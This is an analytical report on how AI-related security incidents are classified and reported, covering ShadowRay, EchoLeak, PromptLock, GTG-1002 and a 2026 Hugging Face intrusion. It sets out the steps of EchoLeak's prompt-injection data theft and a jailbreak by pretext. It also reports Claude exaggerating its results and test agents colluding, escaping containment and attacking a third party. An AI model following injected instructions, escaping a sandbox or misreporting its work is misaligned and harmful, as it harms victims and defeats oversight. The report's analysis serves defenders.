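Catalogues of attacks and vulnerabilities treat ShadowRay as both a cybersecurity case and an AI case. MITRE's *ShadowRay* is an entry in ATT&CK, the catalogue for computer networks, while INCIBE's *CVE-2023-48022*, a Spanish vulnerability record, links to a case study in ATLAS, the catalogue for AI systems. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, includes the flaw because developers use Ray to build and run AI systems. That is a sensible reason to warn them, but anyone who counts AVID's entries as weaknesses in models will wrongly include this one.

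Conventional attacks on AI infrastructure are not rare, although nobody knows reliably how often they happen. The hijacked computing resources in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey are another example. A company running AI should expect attacks like these as well as attacks on its models.

### What a firewall does not repair

It would also be a mistake to treat ShadowRay as nothing more than a server break-in. Suppose the insurer from the earlier examples trained its repair-cost model on an exposed Ray cluster. It closes the port, rebuilds the machines and changes every credential. If an attacker had altered the model or its training data, the insurer could copy the damage straight back onto the clean machines. A responder who understood AI systems would therefore add several checks:

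1. Compare the hash of each weights file with one recorded before the first sign of intrusion and stored where the cluster could not change it.
2. Compare the training data with a backup from before the intrusion.
3. List every model trained while the cluster was open, and check the training code. A model that learned from corrupted data will still match a hash that the insurer recorded after training.
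4. Scan model files before loading them. Some formats can run code when opened, including the pickle format that Lumelsky and Elbaz saw on compromised machines.
5. Review any online model collection whose token was on the cluster. Oligo found Hugging Face tokens that would have let an attacker replace a company's published models, in which case everyone who had downloaded them would need a warning.
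6. Compare stored customer requests and answers with independent copies, if there are any, because an attacker could have changed either on the cluster.

The insurer could also run old photographs through the model and check whether the estimates have changed. This may reveal crude damage, but it would miss a backdoor unless one of the photographs contained its trigger. If the attacker could read the weights, the insurer should also assume that a copy exists elsewhere, and repairing the model will not remove it.

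How far to take these checks depends on the evidence and on what the model does. Comparing hashes is quick, while retraining a large model can be expensive, and the attackers Oligo observed were mainly interested in processors. For a model that estimates repair bills, matching hashes and an unchanged copy of the data would probably be enough. A hospital that could not find a trustworthy copy of a diagnostic model would have a much stronger reason to retrain it.

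## EchoLeak: a prompt injection recorded as a software vulnerability

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on deceiving a model, which the ShadowRay attackers never had to do. Copilot is a language-model assistant that answers an employee's questions using the emails, files and chats the employee can open. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs showed that an outsider could email an employee and make Copilot send confidential data to the outsider's server, without the employee clicking on anything. In June Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, in the same public list as Ray's missing authentication.

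### How one email could get data out

Before Copilot answers a question, it searches for relevant material and places what it finds in the prompt, next to the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The material can include email from strangers. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, retrace the attack from Aim Labs' account:

1. The attacker sends an email with instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary business request to the human recipient. Microsoft had a filter that looked for prompt injections, but this wording got past it.
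2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the email's instructions and writes the most sensitive details it can find into a web address on the attacker's server. The email also tells it not to mention the email.
3. Copilot's software removes outside links from answers, but it recognises only the usual way of writing them. The attacker has the model use another notation, which puts the address on a separate line, and the link survives.
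4. The address supposedly leads to an image. The chat window loads images automatically, so it requests the address, with the stolen data inside it, as soon as the answer appears.
5. The window may load images only from approved addresses. One of these belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web pages on request, so the attacker has this service fetch the address instead.

The filter in the first step may have been a trained model, in which case getting past it was a form of evasion. The second step was the prompt injection. The last three steps exploited ordinary software: an incomplete filter, a window that loads images automatically, and a trusted server that fetches whatever an outsider specifies.

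Fixing either of the last two weaknesses would have stopped the automatic leak, but the employee could still have clicked a link and sent the data that way. If the model had not followed the instructions in the email, there would have been no link to click. EchoLeak is therefore an AI security threat, even though most of the chain was conventional and the attacker needed only an email account and no AI tools.

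EchoLeak works only if the employee asks Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. The usual description, "zero-click", is therefore slightly misleading, although the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link.

### Whether anyone was harmed

Microsoft partly fixed the flaw in April 2025 and finished the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, marks the flaw as not exploited and says Microsoft published the record for transparency. Microsoft said no customers were affected, according to The Hans India's *AI Security Alarm*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use.

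These assurances appear to rest largely on Microsoft's word. A customer would have found them hard to check, because the employee would have seen at most a broken image. But Microsoft ran the Teams service that fetched the attacker's address, so the company may have had logs to search.

On this evidence, EchoLeak was a vulnerability that researchers demonstrated, not an incident, which makes it a hazard in the OECD's terms. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which a prompt injection was "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in real use. That is too strong if only researchers ever did it. The attack was also less new than they imply. Willison (2025), writing on the day of publication, called it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In the form he described, the victim still had to click.

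### What a defender learns from the CVE record

The record is short. These are its main fields, as GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces them:

| Field | Entry | Use to a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Title | M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability | Identifies the product and the kind of damage |
| Description | An attacker can use "Ai command injection" to disclose information over a network | Shows that AI is involved, but not that the attack arrives by email |
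| Version | "-" | None, since customers cannot choose a version |
| Weakness type | CWE-74, injection | Little, because the type is very broad |
| Severity | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | Helps rank the flaw against others |
| CISA's assessment | No known exploitation; attack can be automated; total technical impact | Helps judge urgency |
| Tag | Exclusively hosted service | Shows that Microsoft runs the software |
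| References | Microsoft's advisory and Aim Labs' account | Lead to the fix and the details of the attack |

The two severity scores come from the same method. CVSS gives one number for how easy a flaw is to exploit and another for its impact. Microsoft and NVD both arrived at 3.9 for ease. NVD put the impact at 3.6, and the two numbers add up to 7.5. Microsoft put it at 4.7, because it thought an attacker could also alter some data. It also judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component, and in that case the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08:

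1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

The flaw is rated "critical" or "high" depending on where the scorer draws the line between Copilot and the employee's files. That line is hard to draw because Copilot is designed to read those files.

Both scorers also rated the attack's complexity as low, which in CVSS means an attacker can expect it to work repeatedly. But a language model may follow an instruction one time and ignore it the next, and CVSS has no separate metric for how often an attack succeeds.

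GCVE adds an automated estimate of the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited within the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026 the estimate for EchoLeak was about 7 percent, higher than for roughly 94 percent of vulnerabilities. Such an estimate is useful when some customers have not yet updated their software, but Microsoft had fixed this flaw for every customer 18 months before that date.

The record omits several details that an AI engineer would want: the model and its version, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and which guardrails (the filters around the model) were in place and which failed. Copilot's customers could have done little with these details, and Microsoft had a reason to withhold some of them from attackers. The details would have been more useful to someone building a similar assistant, who needs to know which protections not to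 rely on.

That person might not find the record, because CVE records are organised by product and this one lists only Copilot. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that EchoLeak exploited design flaws typical of assistants that retrieve documents. A company that had built its own assistant could search for that assistant's name, find nothing, and conclude that the assistant was safe.

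Microsoft could have included more detail in the same format. A November 2026 record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI product, lists the function and file where a prompt injection was possible, the version that fixed it (2.53.0), and a link to the changed code. It also gives two weakness types, one for prompt injection and one for mixing untrusted data with trusted data. The CVE format has no dedicated field for a system prompt or a guardrail, but much of what is missing from the EchoLeak record could have gone in the description.

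EchoLeak's weakness type is a problem for anyone counting attacks on models. CWE has had an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since November 2024, nearly seven months before Microsoft published EchoLeak, but Microsoft didn't use it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), last modified that August, gives the older type CWE-77, command injection, and the current record gives the even broader CWE-74. GCVE lists only 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, and EchoLeak is not one of them.

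There may be a reason for this other than carelessness. EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection, and MITRE warns in its entry for CWE-1427 that a different type might be needed when the prompt includes material from an untrusted third party, as happens in such attacks.

### The case for using existing systems

CISA set out its position in August 2023, well before EchoLeak, in an essay by Lai and Spring titled *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argue that AI is a type of software and that its makers should start with existing software security practices. They want AI flaws to receive CVE numbers, and models and training data to be included in a software bill of materials, the list of a product's components.

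They also argue that AI-specific problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's answers can craft a deceptive input, but can get the same result by breaking into the server, which attackers already know how to do. ShadowRay supports this. EchoLeak supports it less directly. The attacker did not have to break in anywhere, but better conventional controls on links and images would have kept the data inside the company.

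Lai and Spring accept that the altered inputs used in evasion differ in practice from the bad inputs that security engineers are used to, even if the idea is similar. They argue that engineers should start with established practices and add to them where AI requires it.

The position had not changed much by 2026. The programme of that year's VulnCon, a conference on vulnerabilities, included a talk by Spring called "AI Systems Are Software Systems". MITRE cites the talk and the essay in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, its guide to CWE published in April 2026. The guide has one group of weaknesses specific to AI and another of general weaknesses that often appear in AI products, so it draws the distinction this report is about inside an existing system. But the first group has only four entries, and three of them, including prompt injection, are also in the second. CWE-74, EchoLeak's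 current type, is in neither group.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has also extended its existing disclosure work to AI. The centre helps researchers and companies with coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), a set of slides from the centre's parent, the Software Engineering Institute, discussed what would follow if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. In *CVD for AI/ML*, a note on the centre's disclosure guide, ahouseholder (2024) proposed covering AI as a special topic, much as the guide treats internet-connected devices. By then, the centre's staff had written a white paper on their lessons from AI cases and planned to work it into the guide.

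Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes a more recent project that follows the same pattern. FLARE-AI is a web form that turns an account of an AI flaw into a standard report and can send it to developers or government agencies. It mirrors the platform the CERT Coordination Center already uses to handle software flaws.

Coordinated disclosure worked well for EchoLeak, and it didn't require a new procedure for AI. Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, Microsoft had about four months to repair it, and the public learned the details only after the repair.

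The CVE Program published guidance on AI flaws on 18 February 2025, between Aim Labs' report and Microsoft's record, and its AI working group has been collaborating with its CWE counterpart. Finding the capacity to handle AI flaws may be harder than deciding whether they belong in CVE. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record that participants' workloads had increased sharply. This could be a reason not to handle every AI flaw through CVE, although a separate system would need many of the same experts.

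Companies disagree about which AI flaws should get CVE numbers. NVIDIA argues that a number usually belongs to the application or framework around a model and seldom to the model itself. OpenAI (2025) assigns numbers to technical flaws that outsiders find in its products. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that poisoning and evasion fall outside the scope of CVE because no ordinary patch or change of settings resolves them. EchoLeak fits NVIDIA's rule, since its number was assigned to Copilot and not to the language model inside it. The rule would be harder to apply to a poisoned model that many companies have downloaded, because every application that uses the model would inherit the damage.

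### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

Microsoft classed EchoLeak as a kind of injection, a family of flaws that security engineers have dealt with for nearly 30 years. The most familiar is SQL injection, named after a language for querying databases. Suppose the insurer's website asks for a policy number and puts the customer's input directly into a query. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change the query so that the database returns every policy.

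A parameterised query reliably fixes this. The developer gives the database the command first and the customer's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

Language models have no equivalent, according to David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, or pieces of text, and predicts which token comes next. Developers can make an attack harder by labelling the email as data or training the model to give it less weight. But the model has no separate channel for data, so there is always some chance that it will treat a sentence in the email as an instruction. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate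 prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a long-standing security term for a program with special access that an outsider tricks into misusing it. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should limit what it can do when someone fools it. He likes the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more access than that person has. Under this rule, Copilot could not have read a stranger's email and confidential files in the same session, but it would also have been less useful to an employee who wanted to compare the two.

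MITRE's entry for CWE-1427 rates cleaning up user input as highly effective, while David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Both are right, but about different kinds of input. In one of MITRE's examples, a chatbot explains the difference between two CWE numbers, so the developer can reject anything that isn't a CWE number. That kind of check wouldn't work for Copilot, because an email can legitimately contain almost any sentence.

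MITRE also responds to the NCSC's argument in its 2026 guide, though not by name. It suggests that the distinction between instructions and data may matter less for CWE than AI specialists assume, because CWE classifies insecure behaviour whether it comes from code, settings or training. This is reasonable for a catalogue, but a responder still has to know the cause of the behaviour, because it determines whether a repair can be complete.

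### Closing the case too early

Suppose the insurer has built its own assistant, which reads claimants' emails and internal claim files, and someone has used EchoLeak's method to extract data from it. The responder, who has spent years dealing with SQL injection, finds that the link filter missed one way of writing links, and a developer corrects the filter. They resend the original email, nothing leaks, and she records the vulnerability as fixed.

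If the developer had fixed a database query by rewriting it with parameters, this would have been a sensible way to finish, at least for that query. Here the fix blocks only one route for sending data out, and the model can still follow instructions from strangers. The next attacker may use another kind of link, or have the assistant forward a claim file if it can send email. Passing one test also proves little, because the model may respond differently the next time. MITRE's entry recommends running each test several times, and testing again whenever the developer changes the model or updates its weights.

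A responder who took the NCSC's view would make the same correction but keep working. She would stop the assistant from opening claim files while it reads outside email, and block it from loading images from outside the company. She would test reworded versions of the attack and log the assistant's use of its tools, since David C expects attackers to need several attempts and failed requests may give them away. She could then close the ticket for the link filter, but the insurer would keep prompt injection on its list of accepted risks and make someone responsible for it. If the insurer could not accept the remaining risk, it should not use a language model for this job.

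Reports of Copilot flaws continued after the May 2025 fix for EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes one from October 2025 with the same title as EchoLeak, the same 9.3 score and identical answers to every CVSS question. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* followed, again with no action for customers to take. The records are too brief to show whether these flaws were ways around the May 2025 fix or different weaknesses, which would matter to a customer deciding how far to trust Copilot.

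### What the case means for each side

EchoLeak is strong evidence that existing cybersecurity reporting can handle an AI flaw in a particular product, which counts against the claim that adapting it to AI must fail. The NCSC's article does not support that claim either. David C rejects a comparison with one older flaw but substitutes another from the same field, and his remedies, such as limiting access and keeping good logs, are ordinary security practice. Security teams already deal with weaknesses they cannot patch, such as employees who believe phishing emails.

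A better argument for separate AI security reports is that other companies with similar assistants could learn how the attack worked from Aim Labs but not from the fields of the CVE record. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) had to build a system of AI agents to sort CVE records into attacks on models, flaws in AI components and flaws unrelated to AI. A dependable label in each record would have made much of that sorting unnecessary.

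Some of this would be easy to improve without a new system. Microsoft could add CWE-1427 to the record alongside the broader type and mention the email in the description. It could also state whether its fix changed how Copilot handles text from strangers or only blocked the routes data left by. Reddy and Gujral describe changes of both kinds, including the removal of certain links and images from incoming mail and a reported option to keep outside messages away from Copilot. A company that used this option would be better protected against a reworded attack email than one that relied on the filters, but nothing in the CVE record would lead a company to look for it.

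## PromptLock and GTG-1002: AI as the attacker's tool

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced it had found ransomware that used a language model to write its own code. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so the attacker can demand money. The attacks on Ray and Copilot targeted AI systems, but this program used a model supplied by the attacker and could run on a computer whose owner had no AI.

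ESET (2025) named the program PromptLock and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET researchers had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus programs to check. The program turned out to be a research prototype from New York University (NYU).

### What the prototype did

Most ransomware contains finished malicious code. PromptLock contained instructions in plain English and worked in four steps:

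1. It sent the instructions to gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download from OpenAI, through Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines.
2. The model wrote short scripts in the programming language Lua.
3. PromptLock ran the scripts, which listed the victim's files, looked for sensitive ones, and copied or encrypted them.
4. The model wrote a ransom note.

The model did not have to be on the victim's computer, because an attacker could connect PromptLock to a server elsewhere.

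*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) tested the design with two models on a simulated personal computer, company server and industrial controller. The models almost always chose the form of attack the researchers expected for each machine. On the controller, they found only 63 to 69 percent of the sensitive files. The smaller model, which is the one in ESET's samples, wrote the encryption code correctly in one of eight runs. In one test, the larger model refused to write code to read out private files, but the attack continued without that step.

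The prototype also started on a machine that the attacker had already broken into, and it could not spread to other machines or gain extra privileges. The model therefore did the work of a ransomware gang's programmers, but the attacker still had to break in by other means. Any defense that would have kept out an ordinary gang would also have stopped PromptLock from getting in.

AI could still change what defenders have to do. A complete attack cost about $0.70 at commercial prices, so criminals might target victims who were previously too small to be worth the effort. The scripts differed on every run, which makes them hard to recognise by hash. In one monitored run, the program encrypted only a few selected files, without the burst of disk activity that reveals much ransomware. Raz and colleagues suggest monitoring access to sensitive files, planting decoy files, and controlling connections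 to outside language models.

### What ESET corrected

The NYU team uploaded its program to VirusTotal during final testing, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that the team did not clearly mark the upload as academic work. The team's paper states that nobody released usable samples, which is hard to reconcile with uploading the program where ESET could obtain it. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* partly defends that statement by saying that the program does not work outside the laboratory.

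ESET updated its announcement on 3 September to say that academic researchers had contacted it and that their study's prototype "closely resembles" the PromptLock samples. ESET withdrew nothing and still called PromptLock the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

ESET described PromptLock from the start as a probable proof of concept or unfinished work, and had seen no attacks with it. Some accounts overstate its error. iTnews wrote that ESET had judged the files to be functional ransomware from malicious actors, and NYU wrote on its own page that analysts mistook the prototype for real malware. ESET's mistake was one of emphasis, when its press release of 27 August called PromptLock a proof of concept and, in the same sentence, a threat that was "very real".

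### What defenders were told meanwhile

Press coverage contained two further mistakes, both in CyberScoop's *Researchers flag code that uses AI systems to carry out ransomware attacks*. The article reported that ESET claimed to have found the ransomware "in the wild", which normally means that criminals are using it. It also described PromptLock as essentially a prompt injection, but PromptLock's makers wrote the instructions and chose the model themselves, so they didn't need to insert instructions into somebody else's system.

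Thailand's national computer emergency team repeated the second error. ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), an alert dated 28 August, cites the CyberScoop article and says the malware uses prompt injection. It then says ESET had stressed the danger of giving AI agents high-level access without safeguards. The CyberScoop article made this point about AI security researchers in general and did not attribute it to ESET. A Thai administrator who followed the alert might have spent the day reviewing the company's AI agents, which the malware did not need. The alert still had no correction in February 2026.

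Notebookcheck's *ESET uncovers PromptLock ransomware prototype powered by local LLMs* (2025) advised companies that run their own models to lock down Ollama and restrict who can send prompts. These measures would not stop an attacker who brings their own model, but they are sensible in general, and Raz and colleagues warn that future malware might look for a model on the victim's network.

The day after ESET's update, the security vendor Hive Pro published an advisory, *Experimental AI Ransomware PromptLock Sparks Security Concerns* (2025). It called PromptLock a proof of concept and linked to the NYU paper, but did not mention that a university had made the program. It graded the information A1, the top mark on a scale intelligence analysts use to rate how reliable a source is and how well others confirm its information. Readers could easily take A1 to mean a confirmed threat, although anyone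 checking had confirmed only that the program existed. In late November, Gurucul's *Promptlock poc ransomware* (2025) acknowledged the academic origin and still rated the impact "High".

ESET and Hive Pro listed file hashes, which would help a defender find a copy of the NYU program, but no criminal is known to have used it. Hive Pro's other advice was more useful, particularly to keep tested backups offline. Backups help against any ransomware, so the confusion over PromptLock probably did little damage beyond wasting time. Md Raz, the paper's lead author, was pleased with the attention and told CyberScoop that the "in the wild" label had made the coverage widespread.

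The OECD incident monitor's entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) correctly classed the case as an AI hazard because nobody had suffered harm. An analyst would have learned more about the urgency from the word "hazard" alone than from "first AI-powered ransomware".

### How a paper arrived at 80 percent

While ESET was correcting its announcement, a much larger claim was circulating. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) stated that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks. Two of its four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells tools for managing cyber risk.

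The paper did not examine individual attacks for signs of AI. It labelled certain criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups. Its own figures for 2024 show how this produced the result:

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-enabled |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
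| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes |

The eight groups marked "yes" carried out 2,272 attacks. All ten together carried out 2,811, and this is exactly the number the paper gives as the total of recorded ransomware events:

2,272 ÷ 2,811 = 80.83%

The total therefore apparently excludes attacks by all other groups. The percentage is the share of ten prolific groups' attacks that came from eight of them, and it would be the same if none of the 2,272 attacks had involved AI. The paper also labels its table of these ten groups "AI associated", and if the researchers had applied that label consistently, they would have reported 100 percent.

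The evidence for the labels was weak as well. The paper cites CISA advisories for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, but Gooding (2025) pointed out that none of those advisories mention AI. Those four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or about three-quarters. The evidence for FunkSec was better, since the security company Check Point had described it as AI-powered, but FunkSec accounted for only 74 attacks.

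"AI-driven" can mean that a group has used AI for something, that it used AI in a particular attack, or that AI carried out the attack. Siegel and colleagues had some evidence of AI use in the first sense, and only for some groups, but their summary describes AI "automating entire attack sequences". Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, then told security professionals that 80.83 percent of the incidents "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic was not theoretical.

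The paper also mixed up attacks that use AI with attacks on AI. Its list of "AI-powered" attacks includes poisoning a model and deceiving a fraud detector with altered inputs, but an attacker can do either without using AI. Even if the count had been sound, the paper could not have shown how often criminals attack models.

Critics challenged the paper in late October 2025. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, wrote that incident responders still find attackers getting in with stolen credentials and through unpatched devices at the edge of a network. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that MIT Sloan had withdrawn the paper, and Techzine reported that the school had announced a revised version.

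Beaumont overcorrected when he wrote that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already reported in August 2025 that a criminal used Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal and write extortion demands. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* also distinguished the NYU prototype from what criminals were already doing.

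A later case is closer to what the withdrawn paper described. According to SoftwareSeni's summary of research that the security firm Sysdig disclosed in July 2026, an AI agent operated ransomware called JADEPUFFER. When a login failed, the agent worked out why and had an alternative running in 31 seconds. The agent got in through CVE-2025-3248, a publicly numbered flaw in Langflow, a framework for building AI applications. SoftwareSeni concludes that defenders had no signature to match, but they could have looked for that flaw in the usual way, whether a person or an AI was exploiting it.

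### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation with real victims and far more use of AI than the PromptLock samples had shown. Anthropic labelled the group behind the operation GTG-1002 and believed the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September.

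According to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in only a handful of cases. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, together with widely available security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation independently, but it sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by reporting logins that did not work.

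The 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's estimate, and its meaning depends on what one counts. An agent can send thousands of requests while a person makes a few decisions, such as which ministry to attack and whether to use a stolen login. If every step counts equally, AI did nearly everything, but the few human decisions may have mattered more. People also chose the targets, whereas in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

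Still, this figure is much better evidence than the withdrawn paper's. Anthropic could read what the attackers had asked Claude to do, whereas Siegel and colleagues inferred the use of AI from a group's name. But outsiders could not check Anthropic's figure, and the company had a commercial interest in making its model look capable, although it was also reporting that its safeguards had failed.

### One campaign, two kinds of event

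The first event took place on Anthropic's service. Claude's training should have made it refuse to break into other people's networks, so the attackers told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. People usually call this a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak exploits how the model responds to its inputs, so for Anthropic this was an AI security threat.

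Anthropic had to respond to the GTG-1002 attack because only Anthropic could see the accounts and change the safeguards. According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, the company banned the accounts, added new classifiers (models that look for signs of misuse) and notified the affected organisations.

Raz and colleagues at NYU had similarly worded each of PromptLock's requests to look legitimate and never showed the model the whole plan, though they did not consider this a jailbreak. If a criminal had done the same, OpenAI could not have banned them, because gpt-oss-20b runs on the user's own machines. The researchers chose such models partly because a commercial provider might have suspended their account. How a developer can respond to misuse therefore depends on whether it still controls the model.

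The other events were the separate intrusions at each victim. If an agent entered a bank's network with a stolen password, the bank had to respond as it would to any other stolen password and check whether the intruder had left a way to get back in. Better safeguards on Claude would not have secured the password or removed that access. The bank had no reason to test its own chatbot unless the intruder had reached it. For the bank, this was an AI-enabled attack through a conventional weakness.

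The use of AI did matter to the victims, because an agent can try many logins and search many systems in the time a person needs for a few. A security team that normally investigates an alert the next morning may therefore be too late. This is a reason to respond faster and automate some of the response, but the weaknesses to look for stay the same.

An incident database could record the campaign as one misuse event linked to a separate record for each intrusion. A single "AI attack" entry would hide how many victims there were and that the model's developer also had an incident.

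### The missing indicators

Security researchers, including Beaumont, complained that Anthropic's public report contained no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses. Without these, companies outside the 30 targets could not search their logs for signs of GTG-1002, and independent analysts could not compare the campaign with groups they already tracked.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners, who may have received details that the public did not. This would have helped the victims Anthropic knew about, but any it had missed would have benefited only if one of those partners passed a warning on.

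ESET published seven file hashes for PromptLock, a prototype that had not been used in an attack, but Anthropic published none for the GTG-1002 campaign against about 30 organisations. The missing hashes mattered less than the missing server addresses, because if the attackers mostly used common tools, the hashes would also have matched copies that honest testers use every day. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its victims or an investigation, but it could have published a few server addresses without naming anyone.

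### What each reader needs

A report on a campaign like GTG-1002 has several kinds of reader, and they need different facts:

| Reader | What they need to know | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the misused model | Which accounts and prompts got past the safeguards, and when | Ban the accounts and look for other users doing the same |
| Victim's responders | How the intruder got in, and what it opened or copied | Close the way in, revoke logins, search for hidden access |
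| Other possible victims | The intruder's addresses, tools, techniques and speed | Search their logs and block what they can |
| Anyone counting attacks | What AI did in this attack, and how investigators know | Keep attacks *with* AI apart from attacks *on* AI |

Anthropic has mapped misuse of its models to ATT&CK techniques. The mapping helps the third group because defenders already organise their detection around ATT&CK, but it does not replace the addresses.

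Suppose GTG-1002 had entered the insurer's network with an employee's stolen login. If the warning read only "AI attack", the insurer's engineers might start by checking the claims chatbot while the intruder was still logged in. Anthropic's staff would not know whether someone had attacked Claude, copied it or used it to attack others. With a slightly longer warning, such as "Intrusion through a stolen login, carried out with a jailbroken Claude account", the insurer would know to check its login records, and Anthropic would know to investigate the account.

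## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: an attack by AI agents under test

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July 2026, intruders broke into the servers behind it, stole credentials and copied private source code. The company announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the intruders were its AI agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability. No investigator has reported that a person told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

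In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its commercial products, to measure the most they could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but many of them found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet, and looked for anything that might help them pass.

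In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers estimate that about 95 percent of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

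According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a cluster. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appear to concern ExploitGym and a related test.

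### How the classification changed

This chronology starts in June because the agents had caused trouble inside OpenAI before they reached Hugging Face. It draws on the two companies' own accounts.

| Date | Who | What they took the event to be | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders | Activity by agents in an ExploitGym test | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders | A compromised internal server | Rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
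| 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by an AI agent system of unknown origin | Warned users, having already told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI | A breach at a company whose services it used | Asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's responders | Unexpected model behaviour inside OpenAI | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both companies | Probably a single incident | Compared evidence; OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely |
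| 21 July | OpenAI | An "unprecedented cyber incident" caused by its own models | Told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour (agents acting against their developers' aims) and failed containment | Published its findings and planned changes |

The two companies connected their investigations almost by chance. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

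Hugging Face had extracted indicators of compromise from its logs by 16 July but published none with its announcement. If Hugging Face had already noticed the server name and published it, OpenAI might have recognised the name on 17 July. However, it is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the name, and a company has reasons to withhold such details during an investigation.

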